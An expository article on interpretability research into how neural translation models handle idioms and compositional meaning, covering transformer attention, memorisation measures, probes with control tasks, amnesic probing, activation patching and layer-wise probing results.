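# How neural translation models combine memorised phrases and meaning: the evidence from interpretability research

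## What does it mean for a translation model to memorise a phrase or compose its meaning?

A neural machine translation (NMT) model is a neural network that learns to translate from pairs of sentences, each consisting of a source sentence in one language and its translation, the target, in another. No training set contains every sentence people will want to translate, so the network has to build most translations out of smaller pieces. For example, a model that has learnt Dutch counterparts for the words in "John kicked the ball", and the order in which Dutch puts them, can produce "John schopte de bal" even if that sentence never occurred in training. The same procedure fails for "Grandpa kicked the bucket", which means that grandpa died. The Dutch is "opa stierf", which can't be built from the ordinary translations of "kicked" and "bucket", so a model that gets this right must have learnt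 something about the phrase as a whole.

The contrast comes from Dankers (2025), *Memorisation meets compositionality in natural language processing*, a doctoral thesis on how far translation models handle both kinds of sentence. The thesis belongs to interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside trained networks.

### Composition and its exceptions

Linguists call the property that "John kicked the ball" illustrates compositionality. In Barbara Partee's well-known formulation of 1984, the meaning of an expression is a function of what its parts mean and of how syntax combines them. The philosophers Pagin and Westerståhl put it more formally. For every syntactic rule α there is a meaning operation r_α such that

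$$\mu(\alpha(u_1,\dots,u_n)) = r_\alpha(\mu(u_1),\dots,\mu(u_n))$$

where μ assigns a meaning to an expression and the u's are its parts. To get the meaning of "kicked the ball", take the meanings of "kicked" and "the ball" and apply the operation that goes with joining a verb to its object. Then do the same one level up, with "John". The operations stay the same whatever the words, which is why anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Janssen carried the principle over to translation in 1998: to translate a complex expression, translate its parts and put the results together as the rule that joins them requires.

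"Kicked the bucket" has the same syntax as "kicked the ball", but combining the meanings of its words in the same way gives the wrong meaning. A grammarian can handle this by listing the whole phrase as a single unit with its own meaning, and a model that memorised the phrase would be doing roughly the same. "Kicked the habit" is a milder case, because once "kicked" can mean "gave up", the rest composes as usual. Both are idioms, phrases whose conventional, figurative meaning does not follow from their words. Because idioms depart from composition to different degrees, Dankers treats compositionality as a continuum.

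Researchers also disagree about how strictly to apply the principle. On a strict reading, a phrase's meaning depends only on its immediate parts. On a looser reading, it may also depend on the structure of the whole sentence. Translation needs some looseness because a correct translation often has different syntax from its source. It also needs some strictness, because two sentences joined by "and" should normally be translated into Dutch as their separate translations joined by the Dutch word for "and".

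Formulaic phrases include idioms, proverbs and some noun compounds. Alison Wray (2002) defined them as sequences of words that are, or appear to be, prefabricated, so that speakers retrieve them whole instead of generating them by grammar. Such phrases can change little without losing their conventional meaning. For example, "he kicked a bucket" does not mean that he died. A speaker who has not learned a phrase cannot work out its conventional meaning from the dictionary definitions of its words.

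Yet the right form does not guarantee the figurative reading. In "The man kicked the bucket off the pavement", the man kicks an actual bucket. An idiom keeps its ordinary words and grammar, so the literal reading remains available, and usually only the context shows which one the writer meant. Researchers therefore call any occurrence of an idiom's words a potentially idiomatic expression, whether its meaning is figurative or literal. Psycholinguists have long argued about whether people try the literal meaning first, retrieve the figurative one directly, or do both at once. A translation model needs both a stored translation and some way of telling when to use it, so that it applies "stierf" ("died") to grandpa but not to the man on the pavement.

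A phrase can also have more than one correct translation. "Out of the blue" can be translated into Dutch as "uit het niets" ("out of nothing"), "plotseling" ("suddenly") or "als donderslag bij heldere hemel" ("like a thunderclap in a clear sky"). Sometimes a literal translation works because the other language has the same idiom. In 2012, Piirainen identified about 500 idioms shared by a range of mostly Indo-European languages.

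### From phrase tables to a single network

Earlier translation systems stored their phrases in a table that people could read. Koehn, Och and Marcu helped to establish this approach, called phrase-based statistical translation, in *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (2003). A program aligned the words of translated sentence pairs, then used the alignments to collect phrases and their translations in the phrase table. Koehn and colleagues found that this worked better than translating from single words, and that fairly simple rules for extracting the phrases were enough. A second component, the language model, was meant to make the output fluent in the target language. Voita explains in *Neural Machine Translation Inside Out* that developers trained these components separately and then combined them.

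We can check whether such a system has stored "kicked the bucket" by looking it up in the table. A "phrase" in the table is any run of consecutive words, so the table may also hold "kicked the ball" and fragments such as "kicked the". An entry therefore shows that the system can reuse those words as a unit, but not that translating them one by one would have failed.

An NMT model is a single network that learns the whole task from sentence pairs, without a phrase table or a separate language model. Whatever it has stored about grandpa and the bucket is in the same numerical parameters it uses to translate everything else.

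### Inside the transformer

Most of the evidence concerns the encoder-decoder transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. The encoder processes the source sentence, and the decoder produces the translation.

A tokeniser first splits the source sentence into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Frequent words usually get their own token, while rare words are split into pieces. In Dankers's example, "gobbledygook" becomes "go", "bb", "led", "yg" and "ook". The network then replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of 512 numbers in the standard version of the original model, and adds a second vector encoding the token's position. At this stage, "bucket" has the same vector in every sentence, apart from the position information.

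Six layers then transform the vectors in turn. The vector that represents a token at a given layer is its hidden state, and it changes with context because of self-attention, the mechanism by which tokens draw on others in the same sequence. From each hidden state the layer computes three further vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying it with matrices that the network learnt in training. To update "bucket", the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token in the sentence, including "kicked" and "grandpa". Each dot product is a score for how much that token should count. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the result for "bucket" is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. For all tokens at once:

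$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of the matrices Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the length of a key. Vaswani and colleagues divided the dot products by the square root of d_k because they suspected that large dot products push softmax into a region where the network gets almost no signal to learn from. Each layer runs eight attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, so different heads can pick up different relations between words.

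After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. Some researchers regard these networks as a kind of memory, in which one half detects a pattern in the input and the other supplies the associated content. Each step also adds its input back to its output, so a layer adjusts a hidden state instead of replacing it.

Dankers shows the attention weights for "The news came out of the blue" in an English–Dutch model. Averaged over layers, "out", "of" and "the" all attend strongly to "blue". This could mean that the encoder groups the idiom as one phrase, or it could simply reflect the tendency of nearby tokens to attend to one another. A single sentence is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

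The decoder has six layers as well. Its self-attention covers only the target tokens produced so far, and each layer contains an additional step, cross-attention, by which the decoder draws on the encoded source. The formula is the same, except that the queries come from the decoder while the keys and values come from the encoder's output. At the top, the decoder assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. For a source sentence x and a translation y of m tokens, the model thus computes

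$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{m}P(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

and produces the translation one token at a time, feeding each token back in before it predicts the next. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search, which is more usual, carries several partial translations forward and finally selects the one with the highest overall probability.

Suppose the decoder has already produced "opa" ("grandpa"). If the next token is "stierf" ("died"), the model has translated "kicked the bucket" as an idiom; if it is "schopte" ("kicked"), the model is probably translating the phrase literally. Training only adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the training translations more probable, and never labels the phrase as an idiom. Each prediction depends on both the source sentence and the target words produced so far, which statistical translation handled with separate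 models.

A large language model (LLM) that translates is typically a decoder without an encoder, trained mainly to predict the next token of ordinary text. The user asks for a translation in a written prompt, and the model continues the text with the translation. The source, prompt and translation form a single sequence, so there is no cross-attention, and self-attention has to connect the translation to its source. In an encoder, the hidden state of "kicked" in "kicked the bucket" can draw on "bucket" from the first layer onwards, but in an LLM of this kind each token can draw only on earlier ones. The hidden state of "kicked" therefore contains no information from the "bucket" that follows, and the model can combine the words of the idiom only at "bucket" or later.

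### Three meanings of "memorise"

Neither kind of network has a table of phrases to inspect, so researchers must infer what it has stored from its translations or from its internal vectors and weights. The usual quality scores are of limited help because they don't show whether the model recalled a phrase or composed it. BLEU measures how many sequences of one to four tokens a translation shares with a human reference, and penalises translations that are too short. COMET is a neural network trained to estimate translation quality. If the reference for "out of the blue" has "uit het niets" and the model writes "plotseling", BLEU gives no credit for the word, even though it is a good translation. COMET would probably score it higher.

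The word "memorise" causes trouble of its own, because the literature uses it for at least three different things.

A translation model has memorised a phrase when it has stored a translation for the phrase as a unit. Translating "grandpa kicked the bucket" requires this, because the meaning can't be worked out from the words alone.

Counterfactual memorisation measures how much better a model predicts the target of a training example when it has been trained on that example than when it has not. In translation, each example is a whole sentence pair. Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023), in *Memorisation Cartography*, used this measure to place five million sentence pairs on a map between memorisation and generalisation. Every pair gets a score, so memorisation in this sense is a matter of degree.

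Extractive memorisation means that a model reproduces a full training target when given only part of the source. In *Finding Memo*, Raunak and Menezes (2022) trained a large transformer on 48.2 million English–German pairs and counted a target as memorised if the model reproduced it from no more than the first 75% of the source sentence. One training pair translated "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses" as "Warum in Peru studieren?", which leaves out the courses. The model produced that exact translation from the first two thirds of the source, and again when the researchers changed "Spanish" to "University", "Short" or "Summer". Of 100,000 sampled pairs that occurred once in the training data, 174 met the criterion. In the whole sample, 520 of 208,242 pairs (0.25%) met it, but more than half of the sample consisted of repeated pairs, so this rate is not an estimate for the whole corpus.

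A model can learn a phrase as a unit without having high counterfactual scores for the training pairs that contain it. If a thousand training pairs translated "kicked the bucket" with a verb for dying, removing any one of them would hardly change how the model translates the phrase. The phrase would therefore add little to each pair's score, even though the model had learnt the idiom as a unit. Dankers makes the related point that a long sentence containing an idiom requires memory for the idiom, not for the whole sentence.

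In the Peru example, memorisation causes the error, whereas in the grandpa example composition does. The Peru sentence contains no idiom, and the model could translate it correctly part by part. When Raunak and Menezes replaced "Why" with "You", the missing "Spanischkurse" appeared in the output.

Repetition has opposite effects on the two measures of training examples. Raunak and Menezes found that extractive memorisation was more common among repeated pairs than among pairs that occurred once. Dankers cites work on language models in which duplicated text scored lower on counterfactual memorisation, presumably because a model trained without one copy can still learn from the others. These findings come from different kinds of model, so the comparison is tentative, but it fits the definitions. A low counterfactual score for a sentence containing "kicked the bucket" can therefore mean that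 the model never learnt the idiom, or that it learnt the idiom so well from other sentences that this one made no difference.

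## How can researchers see what happens inside a translation model?

Researchers also examine what the network computes while it translates "kicked the bucket", because scores for training examples can't show whether the model has stored the phrase as a unit. The simplest methods are to record attention weights or hidden states and look for patterns. Attribution methods trace a prediction back to its inputs. In interventions, researchers change something inside the model during translation and check whether the output changes. Interventions are needed because a pattern inside a network can accompany a behaviour without contributing to it.

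### Reading attention weights

Attention weights are easy to obtain because the model computes them for every sentence, and they can seem to measure how important each word is. If the decoder puts a large weight on "bucket" when it produces "stierf" ("died"), a researcher might conclude, perhaps wrongly, that "bucket" was largely responsible for the choice.

A single sentence proves little, so researchers average attention weights over many sentences and compare groups. Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022), in *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, did this for pretrained models that translate from English into seven European languages. Among other things, they measured the weights between the words of a potentially idiomatic expression, and compared figurative expressions that the model had paraphrased with literal ones that it had translated word for word. For cross-attention, they also had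 to know which word in the translation corresponded to the idiom's noun, such as the Dutch word for "bucket", so they ran a separate alignment program on each source sentence and its translation. The program found no counterpart for the noun in up to 34% of the paraphrased sentences, which they excluded.

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if they do, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different outputs. They mainly tested BiLSTMs, a type of recurrent network that predates the transformer, on text classification, question answering and inference between sentences.

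To test the first condition, they compared each word's attention weight with its gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word, and with the effect of deleting the word. The average rank correlation between attention and gradients, where 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from about 0.1 on newsgroup posts to just under 0.5 on medical records. Correlations were higher in simpler networks that process each word separately. This suggests that attention weights become harder to interpret when hidden states mix information from several words, as they do in a transformer.

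To test the second condition, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights and also searched for very different weights that left the output almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the trained model's attention focused on "waste". They found alternative weights that were concentrated on "was" instead and produced the same prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the second experiment. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the network alone, so no trained model had produced the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation without being the only possible one. Film reviews in their data average 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces each review to one number, so many different weightings will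 give the same result.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to match the original predictions while attending to different words. They found such models, but the attention weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. They then used the weights in a simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. On records of patients with anaemia, however, the original and alternative weights did equally well. On two sets of news texts, the original classifier performed almost as well with equal weights as with learnt ones, so it hardly needed attention.

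Neither team tested translation. A translation model chooses among thousands of tokens at every step, so fewer alternative weightings may leave its output unchanged than in a classifier with two answers. But a transformer also has many layers, and in the upper ones the hidden state at "bucket" contains information from "kicked" and "grandpa", so a weight on that position is not a weight on the word alone. Dankers points to two partial remedies from 2020. Abnar and Zuidema accounted for attention in lower layers, while Kobayashi and colleagues considered the size of the value vectors together with the weights, because a large weight on a tiny vector contributes little.

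A consistent difference in attention between figurative and literal phrases is good evidence about how information moves through a layer, but it does not show that the difference causes the translation.

### Comparing hidden states

Researchers can also measure how much a layer changes the hidden state of "bucket". They can't simply compare the vectors number by number, because two layers may encode the same information along different axes. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) first finds the best way to line the layers up. Let the matrices A and B contain the hidden states of the same n tokens at two layers, with one column per token. CCA finds linear transformations W and V that make the rows of the transformed matrices correlate as strongly as possible:

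$$A'=WA,\qquad B'=VB,\qquad \text{similarity}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i$$

Here ρ₁ to ρ_k are the correlations between matching rows, and k is the smaller of the two layers' dimensions. A similarity of 1 means that a linear transformation can turn one layer's states into the other's.

CCA needs plenty of data, because with fewer tokens than dimensions it can find perfect correlations even in random numbers. Dankers and colleagues had too few sentences in some groups to fit W and V separately for each group. They instead fitted W and V on more than 60,000 token vectors from sentences they did not otherwise use, and then applied them to the figurative and literal groups.

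If similarity between adjacent layers is lower for figurative phrases, the layer changes those phrases more. CCA does not show what the layer changes, and the cause could be some other difference between the sentences. To check for this, Dankers and colleagues made the same comparison for nouns outside the idiom. CCA also cannot detect a change if a layer rotates every hidden state in the same way.

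### Reading information out with probes

Probes test for specific information. To find out whether a hidden state distinguishes figurative from literal uses, researchers collect the states of "bucket" and other idiom words from many labelled sentences. They then train a small classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. A linear probe computes

$$\hat{y}=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

where h is the hidden state, ŷ gives a probability for each label, and training sets W and b. The translation model itself stays fixed.

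If "kick the bucket" is nearly always figurative in the corpus, a probe can score well by learning to recognise that idiom. Dankers and colleagues prevented this by keeping all sentences with the same idiom together when they split the data, so that they always tested the probe on idioms that were not in its training data.

The same problem affects probes for grammar. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that labels "walk" as a verb because it has learnt which label goes with that word, without using any information about the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had proposed a test for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might always count as a preposition, and trained a second probe on these labels. Since the labels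 have no linguistic content, the control probe can only succeed by memorising which label belongs to which word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real labels}-\text{accuracy on random labels}$$

Hewitt and Liang tried this with part-of-speech probes on ELMo, a language model that predates the transformer-based ones. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real labels and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8% respectively, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Without the control, the two probes would look equally good, even though the larger one can learn almost any labelling.

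The control also affected how the layers compared. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the word itself easier to identify, which helps a probe that memorises.

One weakness of control tasks, according to *Probing via Prompting* (2022), is that they assume the representation contains no information about the random labels, so that the probe must have learnt them by itself. In that paper, a method that gives a language model the probing question as a prompt scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. It was the least selective method tested by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for caution, but it does not prove that the hidden states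 lack the linguistic information.

A more recent survey of interpretability methods, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), still favours simple probes and recommends comparing them with probes trained on random representations. It also cites a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues on a related method, which looks for a hypothesised algorithm inside a network. They found that if the mapping between algorithm and network is complex enough, researchers can match the algorithm even to a network with random weights.

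Even a well-controlled probe shows only that someone can read information from the hidden states, not that later layers use it. Barez and colleagues note that the information may be left over from earlier processing. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words, uses the information that probes find. A probe could identify where a phrase begins from BERT's hidden states with 85.12% accuracy, against 59.25% for always guessing the more common label. Yet removing this information just before BERT predicted each word did not reduce its accuracy, which went from 94.00% to 94.21%. These figures are so high because BERT's input included the word it was predicting. With the word hidden, accuracy fell slightly, from 57.71% to 56.89%. Across the six properties tested, how well a probe could read a property had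 almost no relation to how much BERT's predictions suffered without it.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the prediction and works backwards. Researchers first developed such methods for images, to find the pixels behind a classification. The method gives the predicted token a total relevance of 1 and passes it down through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the input tokens. In the simplest version, each unit divides its relevance among the units below in proportion to what they contributed:

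$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

R_j is the relevance of unit j, and z_ij is the amount that unit i in the layer below added to unit j. If a unit with relevance 0.8 received 3 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes 0.6 to the first and 0.2 to the second, so the total relevance stays at 0.8.

In translation, the inputs are the source tokens and the target tokens produced so far, known as the prefix. Their shares add up to 1 at every step t:

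$$\sum_i R(x_i)+\sum_{j<t}R(y_j)=1$$

*Neural Machine Translation Inside Out* explains that the first sum, the source contribution, always equals 1 for the first target token because there is no prefix yet. Voita and her colleagues also measured the entropy of the shares, which is higher when the relevance is spread across more tokens. They used the method to study when a model stops following its source, for example after they gave it the beginning of an unrelated translation.

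The shares are relative, so the source contribution can fall because the prefix matters more, even if the source is as useful as before. A model can misinterpret the source and still have a high source contribution. For example, "schopte" ("kicked") could get as large a share from "kicked the bucket" as "stierf" does. The shares also depend on the rule for dividing relevance. Barez and colleagues report that different attribution methods can disagree substantially about the same input.

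Voita and colleagues also stopped the propagation at the attention heads and averaged each head's score over a dataset. Only a few of a typical encoder's 48 heads were important. Some of these attended to a neighbouring position, some linked verbs with their subjects or objects, and one attended to rare tokens. A high score means a head contributed to the predictions the model made, but not that the model would fail without it.

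### Blocking attention and removing heads

Researchers can test what a component does by disabling it. Masking a token in attention sets its weight to zero, so other tokens cannot use information from it. The remaining weights grow so that they still add up to one. If the attention weights for "grandpa" are 0.5 on "bucket", 0.3 on "kicked" and 0.2 on "grandpa" itself, masking "bucket" raises the weight on "kicked" to 0.6 and the weight on "grandpa" to 0.4.

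Dankers and colleagues ran the encoder normally up to a given layer, masked one noun in that layer and used CCA to compare its neighbours' hidden states with and without the mask. This is stronger evidence than attention weights alone, because it shows that the noun affects its neighbours. But if "grandpa" has already picked up information from "bucket" in a lower layer, masking "bucket" higher up will not remove that information. The experiment also measured changes in hidden states, not in translations. In attention knockout, which Geva and colleagues applied in 2023, researchers disable chosen attention connections and observe the effect on the output itself.

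Ablating a head means replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many sentences, then running the translation again. The average is often safer, because zeros can give later layers input unlike any they received in training. If idiom translations get worse while other sentences stay the same, the head contributes something specific to idioms. If everything gets worse, the ablation has damaged the model more generally, so Dankers advises checking performance outside the behaviour being studied after any such change.

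When removing a head has no effect, the result is harder to interpret. Another head may do the same job, so that the model fails only when researchers remove both. Many heads seem to be dispensable. Voita and her colleagues, who ranked the heads in a 2019 paper, state in its title that specialised heads "do the heavy lifting" and that the rest can be removed.

### Removing information from hidden states

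Amnesic probing removes a kind of information instead of a component. Researchers train a probe, delete from the hidden states whatever the probe reads, and let the model continue with the altered states. If w is the direction along which a linear probe separates two labels, the altered state is

$$\tilde h=h-\frac{h^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}\,w$$

Suppose the hidden state of "bucket" is (3, 4) and the probe reads figurativeness from the first number alone, so w is (1, 0). The dot product of the hidden state and w is 3, and the squared length of w is 1, so we subtract 3 × (1, 0) from (3, 4) to get (0, 4). After this step, every hidden state has a zero in the first position, so the probe gives the same output for all of them.

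A new probe may still succeed. If literal uses of "bucket" had the hidden state (1, 1), they would become (0, 1), and a second probe could tell them from the figurative (0, 4) by the second number. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) therefore trains many probes in turn, each on the states that the previous projections have left. Elazar and colleagues stopped when a new probe did no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the commonest label. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) writes the combined operation as a single projection:

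$$P=I-(R_1+\dots+R_k)$$

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and R_i projects a state onto the direction or directions that the i-th probe used. In the example, two probes would remove both numbers and leave (0, 0), erasing the figurativeness along with everything else the hidden state contained.

The same danger exists in real hidden states, which have hundreds of dimensions, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. One removes an equal number of random directions. If that does as much harm, the damage may have nothing to do with the property. The other restores the correct labels and retrains the later layers to see whether performance recovers. For broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, INLP removed 264 directions and BERT's accuracy fell from 94.12% to 61.92%. Removing 264 random directions reduced it only to 89.65%, and restoring the labels after INLP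 raised it to 97.26%. For syntactic relations, INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and accuracy fell to 7.05%. But removing 738 random directions also lowered it to 12.31%, so most of the damage probably had little to do with syntax.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these experiments and compared INLP with more economical methods. Mean projection trains no probes. For each label, it subtracts the average hidden state of all other labels from the average for that label, then removes the resulting direction. BERT's original accuracy was again 94.12%.

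| Information removed | INLP: projections | Accuracy after INLP | After as many random projections | Mean projection: projections | Accuracy after mean projection | After as many random projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relations | 779 | 8.74% | 4.67% | 41 | 79.49% | 93.98% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 765 | 14.60% | 4.86% | 45 | 65.39% | 93.85% |
| Broad parts of speech | 240 | 72.95% | 90.21% | 12 | 86.87% | 94.05% |

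In two of the three cases, random projections reduced accuracy more than INLP did, so the fall in accuracy is not evidence that BERT used the property. Mean projection reduced accuracy much less, but always more than its random control did. LEACE, a method that provably removes all the information a linear probe could use, gave similar results. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend mean projection as the first choice because it needs less computation, though they warn that a few extreme hidden states can distort the averages.

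In the idiom experiments, Dankers and colleagues used INLP with 50 probes to separate figurative expressions that the model paraphrased from those it translated word for word. Removing the information the probes detected turned some of the paraphrases into word-for-word translations, but so did removing information about word frequency. Removing 50 of the 512 directions is a far milder intervention than the ones that all but erased BERT's hidden states. Mean projection would still be a useful check, because it would need only one direction to separate the two groups.

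All these methods remove only what a linear probe can find. The model may hold the same information in another form, so an unchanged output does not prove that it ignores a property. The model may also have used the information before the researchers removed it. Elazar and colleagues suggest this explanation for the phrase boundaries that BERT did not seem to need.

### Moving information between sentences

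Activation patching tests whether adding information is enough to change the output. Researchers run the model on one sentence, save a hidden state, and insert it at the corresponding place while the model processes another sentence. They might take the state of "bucket" from "Grandpa kicked the bucket" and insert it into "The man kicked the bucket off the pavement". If "stierf" (Dutch for "died") then becomes more probable, the state carried information that favours the figurative translation.

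It might also carry unwanted information, for instance that the sentence is about grandpa. A narrower version replaces only the part that a probe reads. With h₁ from the first sentence, h₂ from the second and probe direction w,

$$\tilde h_2=h_2+\frac{(h_1-h_2)^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}\,w$$

If h₁ is (3, 4), h₂ is (1, 2) and w is (1, 0), the patched state is (3, 2). The first number comes from h₁, the figurative sentence's state, and the second is unchanged from h₂. Researchers still have to choose a layer and a token, and a failed patch may only mean that they chose the wrong layer or token.

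Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to suggest where to look and interventions such as patching to test the idea. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reverses this order, training probes to predict which patches will succeed. The hidden states came from an LLM's written reasoning, and patches from earlier positions worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A control has to match the specific shortcut available to a probe, so Hewitt and Liang's random labels for words would not have caught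 this problem.

Steering vectors do not need a second sentence at translation time. Researchers average the hidden states for examples with a property, subtract the average for examples without it, and add the difference to a new hidden state:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{figurative}}-\bar h_{\text{literal}},\qquad \tilde h=h+\alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength of the push. With two groups, v is the same direction that mean projection would remove, so researchers can test the effects of both removing it and adding more of it.

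Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector may fail on other kinds of text or in other models. It can also change several things at once. A vector that makes the model write "stierf" for "kicked the bucket" might strengthen the figurative reading or make words about death more likely in any sentence. Adding the vector to the hidden states of "kicked the ball" would help tell these explanations apart.

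## What do the model's internal states hold about meaning?

To compose a translation of "John kicked the ball", a model needs information about what "kicked" means in this sentence and who kicked what. The training data has no labels for this information, but researchers have used probes to measure how much of it the hidden states contain.

### Grammar and meaning, layer by layer

In *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2020) trained translation models on about 2.5 million sentence pairs each, froze them, and fitted linear probes to their hidden states. The models were recurrent networks (LSTMs), not transformers, with up to four layers. Each probe received the state of one word, or of two words if it had to name the relation between them. It did not see the neighbouring words, so any information about context had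 to come from the translation model.

Some labels give a property of the word itself, such as its part of speech, case or tense. Supertags describe how a word combines with others. For example, "in" takes a noun phrase on its right and forms a prepositional phrase. Semantic tags make finer distinctions than parts of speech, such as between "this" and "that", or between a person's name and a country's. Semantic relations include who performs an action and for whose benefit. For comparison, Belinkov and colleagues gave every word, or pair of words, its most common label in the probe's training data.

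| Property | Language | Probe on all layers | Commonest label | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | English | 95.8% | 90.1% | 1 |
| Full morphology | German | 80.5% | 68.3% | 1 |
| Supertags | English | 91.9% | 72.1% | usually 4 |
| Syntactic relations | English | 93.4% | 67.1% | usually 4 |
| Semantic tags | English | 93.4% | 84.2% | 4 |
| Semantic relations | English | 81.5% | 57.3% | 3 or 4 |

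(For the two semantic tasks, the running text of the paper gives slightly lower figures than its results table, 91.4% and 80%.)

The last column fits a simple picture in which lower layers deal with the word and upper layers with its place in the sentence. When two related words were far apart, accuracy on syntactic relations fell by as much as 25% in the low layers but by less than 5% in the higher ones. The word "and" has one semantic tag when it joins words, as in "murder and sabotage", and another when it joins clauses. In several sentences, the probe on layer 4 correctly tagged an "and" between clauses where the probe on layer 1 did not.

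For semantic tags, however, the upper layers add very little. In a model that Belinkov and colleagues trained to translate United Nations documents from English into French, a probe scored 81.8% on the word vectors that enter the network, 87.8% on layer 1 and 88.4% on layer 4. The first layer accounts for 6 of the 6.6 points gained. The difference between layers 1 and 4 is statistically significant, but it is weak evidence that the upper layers are where the model holds meaning.

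Two controls show that adding layers does not by itself make syntactic and semantic information easier to read. In networks with random weights, syntactic relations became harder to read after layer 1. Belinkov and colleagues also trained a network to reproduce its English input instead of translating it. Its copies were almost perfect, with a BLEU score of 96.6, but accuracy on semantic tags fell from 84.5% at layer 1 to 82.1% at layer 4. Learning to translate does make this kind of information easier to read, but a network can evidently learn to copy sentences without that happening.

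Transformers show a similar but weaker pattern. In *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato and Tiedemann (2018) probed six-layer encoders they had trained to translate from English into seven languages. In the English–German model, precision on parts of speech peaked at 93.18% in the third layer and fell to 87.83% in the sixth. Precision on semantic tags rose from 84.05% in the first layer to 85.91% in the fifth. In the English–Turkish model, which had only about 206,000 training pairs, precision on semantic tags stayed between 78% and 80% in every layer.

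These probes could do more by themselves than those of Belinkov and colleagues. Each was a small decoder with an attention head, so it could combine information from several words even if the encoder had not done so. It also had to produce the right number of labels, which it did less reliably in the upper layers. For parts of speech in the English–German model, the rate of length errors rose from 4.5% in the third layer to 24.1% in the sixth. Some of the apparent loss of grammatical information in the upper layers may therefore be a loss of information about position. That would affect semantic tagging less, because its test sentences averaged 6.4 words, against 21.2 for parts of speech.

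Raganato and Tiedemann also tried to recover syntax from the attention weights by joining the words of each sentence into a tree through the strongest weights. The best attention head scored 38.87 against trees annotated for grammar, while random weights scored about 10. But a tree that simply chains each word to the next scored 35.08, so attention to neighbouring words explains most of the result.

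Belinkov and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and point to an experiment by Bau and colleagues (2019), who altered individual neurons associated with tense, gender and number to change those properties in the translations. This worked fairly well for tense and less well for gender and number. For most of the properties in the table, these experiments don't show whether the decoder uses them.

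### Choosing between the senses of a word

Ambiguous words give a more direct test, because a wrong reading leads to a wrong translation. The German noun "Schlange" can mean a snake or a line of people, and only the rest of the sentence shows which. Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2019), in *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation*, gave a classifier the hidden state of such a noun and the vector of a possible translation, such as "snake" or "line", to predict whether the translation was right for that sentence.

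The baseline classifier received the noun's input vector instead of its hidden state. That vector is the same in every sentence, so the classifier could at best learn which sense was most common. Its accuracy was 63.2% for German–English transformers and 68.9% for German–French. With states from the top of the encoder, accuracy rose to 97.2% and 95.6%, respectively. Most of the gain came from the first layer, and accuracy kept rising with each later layer.

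An earlier study by Marvin and Koehn found no advantage for higher layers. Tang and colleagues, who trained their classifier on about 40,000 examples, point out that Marvin and Koehn used 426 and compared separate models of different depths instead of the layers of one model.

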